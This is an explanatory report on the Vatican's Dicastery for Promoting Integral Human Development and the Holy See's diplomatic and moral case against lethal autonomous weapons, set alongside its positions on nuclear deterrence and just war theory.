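# The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development and the Holy See's case against autonomous weapons

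## The dicastery and who speaks for the Vatican on weapons

The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development is the Vatican department that handles the Catholic Church's work on poverty, migration, health, the environment, human rights and peace. It belongs to the Roman Curia, the central administration through which the pope governs the Church. A dicastery is roughly equivalent to a government ministry. "Integral human development" is a Catholic term for the development of the whole person and of every person, not only of their income.

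The Curia serves the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. The Holy See is itself a subject of international law, and was one before Vatican City became a state in 1929. It signs treaties, exchanges ambassadors with more than 180 states and sits at the United Nations as a permanent observer, so its diplomats may speak there but not vote. Since 2014 its diplomats have argued in Geneva against lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on.

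The speakers who make such statements come from an office other than the dicastery. A reader could easily attribute the statements to the dicastery, because newspapers tend to report them as the word of "the Vatican" and the dicastery is the Vatican's department for peace, with disarmament named in its founding statutes.

### A merger of four councils

Pope Francis founded the dicastery with a short letter, *Humanam progressionem* (2016), dated 17 August. The Vatican made it public on 31 August, and Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis creates new Vatican office for integral human development* (2016) called the new body a "mega-dicastery". The dicastery began work on 1 January 2017, when four pontifical councils ceased to exist: Justice and Peace, Cor Unum (which handled charity and relief), the council for migrants and itinerant people, and the council for health care workers. It took over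 the subject of arms from Justice and Peace, which had published an ethical study of the arms trade in 1994.

In the founding letter, Francis listed the people he had in mind: migrants, the sick, the excluded, prisoners, the unemployed, and victims of armed conflict, natural disasters, slavery and torture. Weapons policy was bound to be a small part of such a broad mandate.

Cardinal Peter Turkson of Ghana, who had led Justice and Peace, was the first prefect, the title for the head of a dicastery. Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Canadian Jesuit, became interim prefect on 1 January 2022 and received a five-year term that April, as America (2022) reported. On 30 June 2026 the Holy See Press Office (2026) announced that Pope Leo XIV had chosen Sister Alessandra Smerilli, the dicastery's secretary, to succeed Czerny from 1 September. Smerilli is an economist and a Salesian sister. The Philadelphia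 Inquirer (2026) called her appointment Leo's first major appointment of a woman to the Vatican hierarchy. Leo made Cardinal Fabio Baggio pro-prefect at the same time. Francis had already paired a sister with a cardinal in this way in another department.

### What the two founding texts give it on arms

Two legal texts have defined the dicastery's job, and they differ on weapons.

The earlier one is the *Statutes of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development* (2016), which Francis approved on a trial basis along with the founding letter. Article 3 lists "disarmament and arms control" among the subjects on which the dicastery gathers information and research, along with armed conflicts and their effects on civilians and the natural environment. Under the same article, the dicastery evaluates this material and passes its conclusions to the bishops' agencies, so that they can act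 where they see fit. It may also talk with governments and international bodies to promote study and public awareness, but only "while respecting the competencies of other offices of the Roman Curia". The main such office is the Secretariat of State, which conducts the Holy See's diplomacy and, under Article 4, has exclusive competence over relations with states.

Francis reorganised the whole Curia in 2022 with a new constitution, *Praedicate Evangelium* (Holy See Press Office, 2022), which took effect on 5 June (Aleteia, *From CDF to DDF and other highlights of Curia changes*, 2022). Twelve of its articles deal with the dicastery, and none mentions disarmament or arms. Article 163 gives the dicastery a general responsibility for "justice and peace" and lists its main concerns as the economy and work, the environment, migration and humanitarian emergencies. Under Article 165 it works to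 prevent and resolve conflicts and to analyse their causes, in consultation with the Secretariat of State. Article 169 has it raise awareness of the need for peace, especially around the Church's World Days.

The omission probably doesn't demote the subject, since a constitution for an entire administration is bound to be less detailed than one department's statutes, and preventing conflicts involves dealing with weapons. The change in the rules on public statements looks more important. In 2016 Francis asked the dicastery to keep a "close relationship" with the Secretariat of State when speaking publicly on matters touching governments. Article 49 of the 2022 constitution makes the Secretariat responsible for "granting approval" whenever any department intends to publish a statement or document on international affairs. A paper from the dicastery urging governments to ban a class of weapon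 would fall under that rule.

### Who negotiates

Under the same Article 49, the Secretariat of State represents the Holy See at intergovernmental bodies and conferences through its Section for Relations with States and International Organizations. The section may ask a dicastery for help "when appropriate", and the dicastery's staff may join a delegation when the agenda concerns their field. The dicastery does research, convenes meetings, publishes, and works with bishops and outside organisations. The Secretariat and its missions to the United Nations in Geneva and New York negotiate and make the formal statements.

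The Holy See has followed this rule closely in practice. Crux's *Vatican official* (2018) reports that Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who headed the Geneva mission, called for a ban on autonomous weapons at a treaty meeting on 22 November 2018. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) covers a statement by Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, a later head of the same mission, who pressed for humans to stay in control of weapons decisions. The New York mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) addressed the risks of new military technology at the UN Disarmament Commission on 3 April 2024. In February 2026, the Holy See sent Monsignor Daniel Pacho from Rome to the Conference on Disarmament. *Holy See* (Watkins, 2026) identifies him as the Secretariat of State's undersecretary for multilateral affairs.

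The two offices work together. Pacho's predecessor, Francesca Di Giovanni, helped open a conference on new technologies at the dicastery in December 2021. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, spoke at the dicastery's disarmament webinar in March of that year. It is harder to tell how much the dicastery's staff contribute to the statements that diplomats read out in Geneva, since these carry only the delegation's name.

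### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. The most widely used one comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva-based guardian of the law of armed conflict. It covers any weapon system that can select targets (search for, detect, identify and track them) and attack them without human intervention. *Vatican official*, The Catholic Spirit's report on Jurkovič's 2018 speech, uses the same definition.

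Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after a person launches or activates it, its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. It need not be intelligent or able to learn. The definition therefore covers some weapons that navies have used for decades, such as ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, as well as a future drone that might search a city for people to kill.

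The Geneva mission had proposed its own definition in a working paper of 7 April 2016, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprinted in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017). The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies and selects a target and triggers action against it "without human supervision". This differs slightly from the Red Cross wording. If a gun fires by itself while an operator watches the screen with a finger on the off switch, the Red Cross definition covers it because it attacks without human intervention. But the gun does not obviously operate without supervision, so the mission's definition may not cover it.

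The mission then broke autonomy down into three things to ask about any armed robot:

1. How much human supervision is there, and for how long? Supervision may lapse for good or only for a time.
2. Can people predict the whole range of its behaviour? A machine that learns or rewrites its own program fails this test by definition.
3. How well do people know the place where it operates, meaning its boundaries, the people and objects inside them, and the events likely to happen there?

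On this account, human control is "significant" only if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any moment, all the possible behaviours are known, and everything in a closed area is known. The mission's example was an unarmed robot that goes into a nuclear power plant to make repairs. The perimeter is well marked, but the robot can reprogram itself, so nobody can say in advance what it might do inside, and that makes it dangerous even without a weapon.

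The booklet's editorial, written by two members of the mission's staff, mainly opposes what it calls "innovative" armed robots, which learn and reprogram themselves with no person overseeing any stage. It says a prohibition on research and development of these robots must be considered. The working paper in the same volume calls for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons in general, and its definition expressly includes weapons that cannot reprogram themselves. A ban on only the "innovative" robots would affect few weapons that any army owned in 2017. The working paper's ban would cover considerably more, and diplomats who say they favour "a ban on LAWS" may mean either.

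### The treaty and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in attached protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and a state is bound only by the protocols it has accepted. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. States held informal expert meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016, then handed it to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works on a text and reports back to the parties.

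The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal by objecting. By May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), 130 states had expressed support for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit or regulate these weapons. A majority of that size would easily pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but one objection could still block a proposal at the CCW's November 2026 meeting in Geneva, which had to consider whether to open treaty negotiations.

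The Holy See joined the convention in 1997 as a full party, with the same rights as France or India, including the right to withhold consensus. The archbishop who speaks for it in Geneva has the title "Permanent Observer", which describes the Holy See's standing at the United Nations, not in the CCW.

### What the dicastery itself has produced

The dicastery has produced little of its own on autonomous weapons. It has held events on technology and on disarmament, but seldom on both together.

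The dicastery organised its first large event on digital technology, a seminar at the Jesuit headquarters in Rome, with the Pontifical Council for Culture on 26–28 September 2019. About 100 people came, among them engineers, ethicists and company representatives. In the dicastery's report, *The Common Good in the Digital Age* (2019), Turkson presents human dignity as the frame for the common good. The report does not mention weapons. On 23 March 2021 the dicastery and a disarmament project at SOAS University of London held the webinar at which Parolin spoke, *Advancing integral disarmament in times of pandemic* (2021). It covered weapons production, proliferation and a global ceasefire.

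The conference of 9 December 2021 came closest to joining the two themes. The programme, *Promoting Integral Human Development and Peace in the Digital Age* (2021), includes a talk on how blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to falsify, could help with nuclear disarmament, and another on AI, social media and political violence. Other talks covered cyber security, financial technology and working life. None covered autonomous weapons, although diplomats in Geneva had already been debating them for seven years.

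The 2017 booklet, subtitled *Ethical Reflections on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Augmented Soldiers*, also belongs with the work of the diplomats. It is by far the most detailed Catholic treatment of the subject from those years. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation, near Geneva, published it. The foundation's director edited it with a member of the Geneva mission's staff, and Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur, wrote the main essays. The dicastery's name does not appear on the title page or in the list of contents.

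The dicastery may well have had more influence through the pope's annual message for the World Day of Peace, on 1 January. It "helps develop and promote" the message, Wooden writes in *Pope's first World Peace Day message draws from his first public greeting*, and Vatican ambassadors then deliver the text to heads of state. Francis devoted the 2024 message to artificial intelligence and peace. On 11 August 2026 the dicastery announced Leo's theme for 2027, "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace", in a *Press Release from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development* (2026). In it, the dicastery warns of the risks of entrusting military decisions to AI and quotes *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal teaching letter) that Leo had presented that May: "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". This three-paragraph announcement of the pope's coming message is the closest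 the dicastery has come to issuing a statement on military AI in its own name.

In 2026 the dicastery also took on a coordinating role on AI within the Vatican. Czerny (2026), in *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, set up a commission of seven Vatican bodies to share information, including on how the Holy See uses AI, and gave the dicastery the chair for the first year. The other members are three dicasteries and three pontifical academies. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the dicastery's report on the session of 17 June, covers ethics, education, guidelines and a possible website, but does not mention weapons. The commission is unlikely to settle the Holy See's position on LAWS, because the Secretariat of State, which handles diplomacy, is not a member.

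The dicastery's website shows the same pattern. None of the six items listed under "Artificial Intelligence", dated from 2024 to 2026, has autonomous weapons in its title, and neither do any of the ten under "disarmament", dated from January 2020 to September 2023. The four most recent disarmament items are about peace efforts and violence in Mexico and Colombia and about a papal peace message. The dicastery's work on weapons has mostly concerned nuclear arms. It hosted a large conference on nuclear disarmament in November 2017, its first year, and the six older disarmament items include a university workshop on nuclear deterrence and two online events on a world without nuclear weapons.

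## Nuclear deterrence, just war and the idea of integral disarmament

The dicastery's nuclear conference of November 2017 took up integral disarmament, a Catholic idea much older than the dicastery. It is the view that states will not give up their arms for good unless they also lose the fear and distrust that led them to arm. Pope John XXIII gave the idea its best-known wording in his April 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris*. He wrote that disarmament had to be complete and "reach men's very souls", or nobody could stop the arms race.

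Integral disarmament is accompanied by a more concrete programme, which diplomats call general and complete disarmament. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales explains in *Called to Be Peacemakers* that this means eliminating weapons of mass destruction, limiting conventional arms, cutting military budgets to what self-defence requires and improving the means of settling disputes. Despite its name, the programme would allow a country to keep an army.

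In *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, Pope John Paul II (1982) asked governments to reduce their arms progressively and equally, and people everywhere to confront, at the same time, the inequalities that breed violence. He told the United Nations that efforts at disarmament were bound to fail without "parallel ethical renewal".

### From conditional acceptance to condemnation

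The same message contains the most favourable judgement a pope has given on nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. John Paul wrote that in current conditions deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" if it was based on balance and served as a step towards progressive disarmament. He told governments not to be satisfied with this minimum. Nebel and Giudetti, in *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church*, call the passage the high point of the Church's conditional approval. The American bishops took the same position in 1983. Fifteen years later, 75 U.S. Catholic Bishops recalled that its conditions had been strict, accepting deterrence only as an interim measure and only if clear steps towards disarmament went with it.

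Francis withdrew the acceptance at the dicastery's conference, held in the Vatican's New Synod Hall on 10 and 11 November 2017. The guest list in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the participants in the International Symposium on Disarmament* (2017) included 11 Nobel Peace laureates and diplomats from Russia, the United States, South Korea and Iran, along with arms experts, bishops, representatives of other faiths and university students. Transcend Media Service's *Nuclear Disarmament Now a ‘Moral Imperative’ as Pope Francis Rejects Deterrence* puts attendance at 350. The Press Office also announced "the chiefs of the United Nations and NATO", but the South China Morning Post's *Pope Francis says nuclear deterrence only provides a false sense of security* (2017) mentions only UN officials and NATO representatives, so the two chiefs may not have attended. One speaker was Beatrice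 Fihn, whose International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had just won the Nobel Peace Prize, according to the Irish Examiner's *International relations can no longer be ’held captive’ to policies of fear* (2017).

At the symposium, the laureates gave Francis a document, which he linked to the humanitarian campaign against nuclear weapons, but the lasting result was a sentence in his own speech. Pope Francis (2017) said in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium* that, if one also considers the risk of an accidental detonation, the threat to use nuclear weapons "as well as their very possession" deserves firm condemnation.

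Someone could read the clause about accidents as condemning arsenals because weapons might go off by mistake, in which case a very safe arsenal might be tolerable. At the Hiroshima peace memorial in 2019, Francis left the clause out and called "the possessing of nuclear weapons" immoral, just like their use.

Ujházi, a Hungarian researcher in military science, describes this as a radical turn away from John Paul's position. On a milder reading, John Paul tied his approval to progress in disarmament, so the approval lapsed when progress stalled. This reading fits the history fairly well but fits the Hiroshima sentence less well, because Francis condemned possession itself, and faster disarmament would not make possession acceptable.

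In the same year as the conference, the Holy See joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans developing, testing, producing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use them. The Holy See was the first state to sign and ratify the treaty, according to American and Japanese bishops cited in Darmoros's *US and Japanese Bishops* (2026). Francis told the conference that the treaty filled a legal gap, since conventions already prohibited chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs. Seventy states had ratified it by December 2026, none of them a nuclear power, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so it covers no existing arsenal. The Holy See presents it as a complement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT),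 which the main nuclear powers joined and whose Article VI commits them to pursue disarmament.

### The case against deterrence and the reply

A nuclear strike on a city kills civilians along with soldiers, and the Second Vatican Council called destruction of that kind a "crime against God and man himself". Deterrence works by threatening such destruction. Condemning the threat as well as the act requires a further premise, that it is wrong to be seriously ready to do what it would be wrong to do. Defenders of deterrence can deny this, since a threat that succeeds kills nobody. Francis did not defend this premise in 2017, but relied on the risk of accident and on the claim that these weapons serve a "mentality of fear" that affects all of humanity, including people in countries with no part in any conflict.

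The Holy See also objects to the cost of nuclear weapons. John Paul II reported in 1982 that world military spending came to $100 per person per year, which was all that many people had to live on. At a conference in Vienna in 2014, the Holy See said that maintaining nuclear arsenals misallocated talent, institutions and funds that governments owed to development. This argument connects disarmament to the dicastery's field, and in 2017 Francis quoted Paul VI's phrase for integral development, "the new name of peace". It is also the argument least specific to nuclear weapons. By John Paul's figures, 80 percent of arms spending went on conventional weapons, and a general might answer that nuclear warheads are cheaper.

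The last premise is that the security deterrence offers is false. Paul VI observed that each side in a balance of power wants a small margin of superiority for fear of falling behind, so the balance keeps turning into an arms race. Francis added in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* that nuclear arms are a poor answer to terrorism, cyberattacks, climate change and poverty. At the United Nations in October 2024, the Holy See's delegation called belief in the deterrent value of weapons "illusory".

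Defenders of deterrence can point out that the great powers have not fought a full-scale war against one another since 1945, and fear of nuclear retaliation is a plausible reason. A country that disarmed alone would also be at the mercy of any rival that did not. John Paul stated the first argument fairly in 1982 before giving his own view. He wrote that many people thought military preparations were the only way to prevent a war that could destroy civilisation. Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence*, a response to the American bishops' 1983 letter, objected that the bishops had failed to reckon with the problems deterrence exists to solve, and that their advice could increase the nuclear danger.

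The Holy See largely concedes the objection to disarming alone. It told the first meeting of the TPNW's parties, in 2022, that no country will give up nuclear arms if it then expects to face "an imbalance of conventional forces inimical to its security", so it wants conventional arms reduced as well. John Paul asked for reductions that were "balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled", and the delegation in 2024 stressed verification. This concession is hard to reconcile with the statement at Hiroshima that possessing nuclear arms is immoral. If possession is immoral today, a government that waits for its rivals to disarm is in the wrong for as long as it waits. The bishops of England and Wales hold both that each state is responsible for its own disarmament and that international agreements are the most effective way to achieve it.

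The Holy See has a weaker answer to the claim that deterrence kept the long peace. Nobody can test whether the Cold War would have gone differently without nuclear weapons, and calling deterrence an illusion doesn't explain the decades in which it appeared to work. The argument from accidents is better because it applies even if deterrence may have worked so far: the system must never fail, and it is unclear how long fallible people can run it without a failure.

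### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Two imaginary cases show how the Holy See's objections to nuclear and autonomous weapons differ. In one, a president with good information deliberates for days and then orders a nuclear strike on a city. A human being has made the decision and can answer for it, but the Holy See would condemn the strike because of whom it kills. In the other, an aircraft with no human operator finds an enemy tank crew in an empty desert and kills only them. The Holy See objects here too, because no person chose to kill those soldiers. Leo XIV writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, a passage that the American bishops' conference quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*.

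The objection that nuclear weapons have indiscriminate effects does not carry over to autonomous weapons as a matter of principle. Vatican diplomats also doubt that a machine can distinguish civilians from combatants, but better sensors could weaken that objection, while no comparable improvement could make a bomb that destroys a city spare its civilians. The objection to deterrence as a threat doesn't carry over either, because the complaint about autonomous weapons concerns how they operate once someone has switched them on. Accordingly, the Holy See condemns the possession of any nuclear weapon, but its proposal to the Geneva review conference of November 2026 would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

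Complaints about military budgets apply to both nuclear and autonomous weapons. But nuclear arsenals draw objections because they are so expensive, while autonomous weapons worry the bishops because they make war seem to demand little of the country waging it. The USCCB grants that protecting one's own soldiers is a laudable aim, but a government that expects few losses will find it easier to start a war.

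The premises about fear and accident do apply to autonomous weapons. Rivals can race to build them out of mutual distrust, as they did with missiles, and software can misread a situation with nobody there to stop it. The defenders' reply applies only in part. A government can argue that its enemies will build either weapon anyway. But it is much harder to argue that autonomous weapons keep the peace by making war too terrible to start, because one of their attractions is that they make war less terrible for the side that uses them.

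Leo himself compared artificial intelligence to nuclear technology when he presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026), he recalled the Church's work for nuclear disarmament, then said that artificial intelligence must "in a similar sense" be "disarmed" and, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. He was comparing two powerful technologies that have peaceful uses and need public control, which is a looser comparison than saying that nuclear and autonomous weapons are wrong for the same reason.

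### Where the two subjects met in 2026

Monsignor Pacho of the Secretariat of State addressed both nuclear and autonomous weapons in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 25 February. The conference is separate from the CCW and includes all the nuclear powers. Crux (2026) reported that Pacho said a stalemate had for years kept the conference from negotiating treaties, which is its purpose. Watkins quotes him as saying that disarmament is "not an end in itself". Pacho called it a tool for building trust, which makes it important to integral human development. He criticised nuclear deterrence for basing international relations on force instead of law and trust. He also criticised autonomous weapons for removing moral judgement and responsibility from combat, and asked for a moratorium on them.

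Pacho expects disarmament to create trust, which a sceptic could call circular because states need trust before they disarm. Small, verified steps are the usual way around this problem, but states took few of them in 2026. In late April the Holy See's delegation told the NPT review conference in New York that modernised arsenals and AI-driven military systems were raising the danger of miscalculation, according to Abouna's *Holy See warns nuclear deterrence heightens global risk* (2026). The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed final document, as Pax Christi International's *Growing concerns after the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) records.

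By autumn, the diplomats were treating AI as a distinct nuclear problem. Archbishop Christophe El-Kassis, who heads the New York mission, told a UN meeting on 29 September that AI in nuclear systems shortens the time for decisions and adds new sources of error, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*. He went further at the first review conference of the TPNW on 30 November, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026). He applied the encyclical's warning about a "culture of power" to nuclear arms and argued that AI in command and control undermines the assumptions of "rational calculation, predictability and verification" on which deterrence depends.

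The likely reasoning is that a threat deters only if the other side can work out what will trigger it and trusts that nothing else will. If opaque software filters the warnings or recommends the response, neither side can be confident of that, and officials have less time to catch a mistake. El-Kassis asked for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", which is close to Leo's wording on lethal force in general in no. 200 of the encyclical. In this case, the objection to autonomous weapons about who decides also applies to nuclear weapons.

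This argument does not by itself prove that nuclear deterrence must end. A defender of deterrence could accept all of it and conclude that governments should keep AI out of nuclear command. Such measures may reduce the risk, but the Holy See wants more. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* reports that one of its diplomats described total elimination as the "only lasting response".

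### Is just war theory outdated?

Just war theory holds that a state may go to war only under strict conditions, including legitimate authority, a just cause and a right intention. Once at war, the state must spare civilians and use no more force than its aim warrants. Aleteia's *The pope says just war theory is over* (2026) explains that Augustine developed the theory as a limit on war, and that Thomas Aquinas, Francisco de Vitoria and the modern Catechism refined it.

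In no. 192 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls just war theory "now outdated" and complains that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He makes one reservation, for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", and recommends dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness as better tools. He says he is reaffirming the point, and Francis had made a somewhat similar one to the UN Security Council in 2023, when he said that "wars are not just, but only peace is just".

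Cardinal Czerny, whose term as the dicastery's prefect had ended that summer, took the sentence literally. Presenting the encyclical in Sofia in November 2026, he said that the pope considers just war theory obsolete, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026). McElroy, in *Cardinal McElroy*, welcomes the change as progress that moves peace-building and nonviolence to the centre of Catholic teaching. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago gave a narrower explanation, telling Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that Leo is concerned about how leaders have used the theory to justify going to war. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, had recently invoked it in response to Leo's criticism of those who "launch bombs", as America (2026) noted.

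Some critics think Leo has discarded just war theory and that the Church needs it. In Pentin's interview *From Augustine to Auschwitz* (2026), John Rist, a historian of early Christianity, argues that history from the fall of Rome to the Second World War shows why moral reasoning about war is necessary. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* objects that the pope, himself an Augustinian, is departing from his own tradition. According to PCh24.pl's *Leon XIV odrzuca doktrynę wojny sprawiedliwej?* (2026), the German social ethicist Manfred Spieker thinks Leo rejects the theory but then indirectly reintroduces it. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* makes a similar point more sympathetically, arguing that Leo can't have repudiated just war criteria because he uses them to judge new military technology.

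That observation seems right. A government that defends itself still has to ask whether the attack is real, whether anything short of force would stop it and how much force is too much, and these are questions from just war theory. Czerny can point to the word "outdated", but the reservation about self-defence keeps much of the theory in use under another name.

The case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) points out that the working paper the Holy See submitted to the November review conference in Geneva doesn't address the dispute. In it, the Holy See argues from international humanitarian law without questioning armed defence. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm have roots in the just war tradition, but they bind states as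 law regardless of a pope's view of the theory. The objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill applies as much to a country defending itself against invasion as to the invader.

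## The moral argument against machines that decide to kill

Vatican diplomats have objected to letting machines choose whom to kill since the first Geneva talks on the subject, in May 2014. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who then headed the Geneva mission, argued that well-programmed machines could not replace humans in decisions over life and death. Such decisions call for compassion and insight, he said in a speech that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprinted, and these qualities are "neither replaceable nor programmable". In 2018, according to The Catholic Spirit, Jurkovič called for keeping "the human person at the heart" of decisions to use lethal force.

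Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, told the GGE that no set of algorithms, however complex, could replicate the human capacity for moral judgement, citing a paper the Holy See had submitted to the 2021 review conference. Leo XIV (2026) wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* (no. 198) that moral judgement "involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, reports that the Holy See used almost the same words in its position paper for the November 2026 review conference and added that machines can only calculate.

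Put together, these texts give the following argument:

1. A decision to kill someone requires a moral judgement about that killing.
2. Moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person.
3. A machine only calculates, and calculation supplies none of these.
4. So a machine cannot make the judgement that a decision to kill requires.
5. People may not hand a decision to kill to something that cannot make that judgement.
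6. So people may not hand decisions to kill to machines.

The diplomats usually leave step 5 unstated, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The step has to be specifically about killing, because people already let machines act by themselves where lives are at stake. For example, Lambert, the philosopher who wrote the booklet's main essays, approves of an aircraft computer that takes over from incapacitated pilots to prevent a crash. Leo's wording, "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions", is broader and, taken literally, might rule out some machines that save lives.

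In 2015 the Geneva mission argued that judgement differs from calculation, drawing on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, for whom prudence is the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular situations and is learned through experience. A judge faces vague terms, gaps in the law and conflicting rules, and must sometimes break a rule as written to serve its purpose. The mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules in the right cases. A year later it added that even a machine able to tell soldiers from civilians could not apply the rule of proportionality, which requires weighing military gain against human suffering, because neither is a quantity.

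### Accountability, error and escalation

The Holy See also uses three arguments that do not depend on what moral judgement is.

One argument is about accountability. Tomasi warned of an "accountability vacuum" after unlawful killings. The mission's 2015 paper is more careful. It says that whoever puts the machine into action remains responsible, under the old legal maxim that a person who makes another do something has done it himself. But that person can blame a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications, and may take less care over civilian deaths as a result. Better technology could answer much of this objection. If a weapon kept a reliable record of what it sensed and why it fired, and the law made its user liable for the result, the user would have few ways to avoid responsibility.

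Another moral argument concerns error. On 3 August 2021 the Holy See warned the GGE about swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones, according to Catholic Review. Catholic World Report's *Vatican* (2021) adds that the Holy See feared indiscriminate effects, contrary to humanitarian law. In a city, a software flaw could affect every drone in the swarm at once. Bias is a related danger. Lambert points out that a machine left to learn from what people around it say and do may treat racist talk as normal, as some chatbots have.

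Better sensors, training data and testing would weaken this argument, perhaps almost entirely. The mission replied in 2015 that, according to the theory of algorithms, no one can absolutely guarantee how a robot will behave. It probably meant the result that no general procedure can predict what every possible program will do. That result doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular restricted program stays within its limits, and no army has an absolute guarantee of how its soldiers will behave either.

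The last argument, about escalation, is that low casualties make war easier to start. Tomasi raised this worry in 2014, the USCCB raised it later, and Leo repeats in no. 197 that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". Progress in robotics would make this worse, since a better robot army spares more of its owner's soldiers. But remotely piloted drones have the same effect, so this is only partly an argument against autonomy. In 2024 the Holy See Mission to the UN quoted Francis on how remote control had already led to a "cold and detached approach" to war.

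A newer version concerns autonomy itself. In the November 2026 paper, the Holy See warned that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Better technology is unlikely to remove that danger, because no army can test its software against software its enemy keeps secret.

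Only the argument from moral judgement would still be a reason to forbid a machine to kill if the machine made no mistakes, recorded everything and never escalated a conflict. That argument therefore has to withstand the hardest objections.

### Machines that obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day comply with humanitarian law better than people do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It does not feel panic or a desire for revenge. Arkin cited an American military survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or their property. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended shot against the laws of war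 and blocks the unlawful ones. He did not think such machines were ready, and he favoured a moratorium until they could outperform soldiers.

Tomasi rejected the "ethical governor" by name, saying that even if such a program worked, it would not be enough because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the killing. In 2015 the mission also responded to the argument that soldiers lose self-control, saying that an officer with serious training in the law and a feeling for human values can make a war less barbaric. No doubt some officers do, but the mission was describing soldiers at their best, while Arkin was comparing robots with soldiers as they actually behave.

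If a machine killed half as many civilians as a human unit would in the same conditions, anyone who still insisted on using the human unit would be accepting the extra deaths for the sake of human judgement. Tomasi's answer commits him to accepting them, though he didn't put it that way. The Holy See could reply that nobody has built such a machine, which is a reasonable ground for a moratorium but not for a permanent ban.

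As a compromise, an army could install Arkin's governor so that it could block a soldier's shot but never fire one. This would fit the encyclical, where Leo writes in no. 198 that it remains important to instil values and sound judgement in artificial systems, as far as possible, and to let them set appropriate boundaries. The governor would prevent some crimes without deciding to kill anybody, but it would not take frightened people out of the fight, which was the other benefit Arkin hoped for.

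### Soldiers who do not reflect and machines that seem to

A soldier who fires at movement in a doorway exercises little conscience, and an artillery crew shelling a map reference twenty kilometres away never sees the people it kills. If the law of war permits such killing, it is hard to see why it should demand conscience from a machine.

Tomasi told the 2014 meeting that studies of soldiers' experiences, which he didn't name, show an innate aversion to killing. The best-known such work, S.L.A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire* (1947), reported that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat, but later historians have found little evidence for the figure. A better reply is that the soldier in the doorway could have held his fire. He has a conscience even when he fails to use it, so a court can try him and he can feel remorse.

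In no. 199 Leo warns that killing becomes morally easier when technology lets people attack "without seeing the face of human beings". This warning applies to artillery and bombers at least as well as to robots. Leo might well accept that, given his general view of war, but a government that intends to keep its artillery will not.

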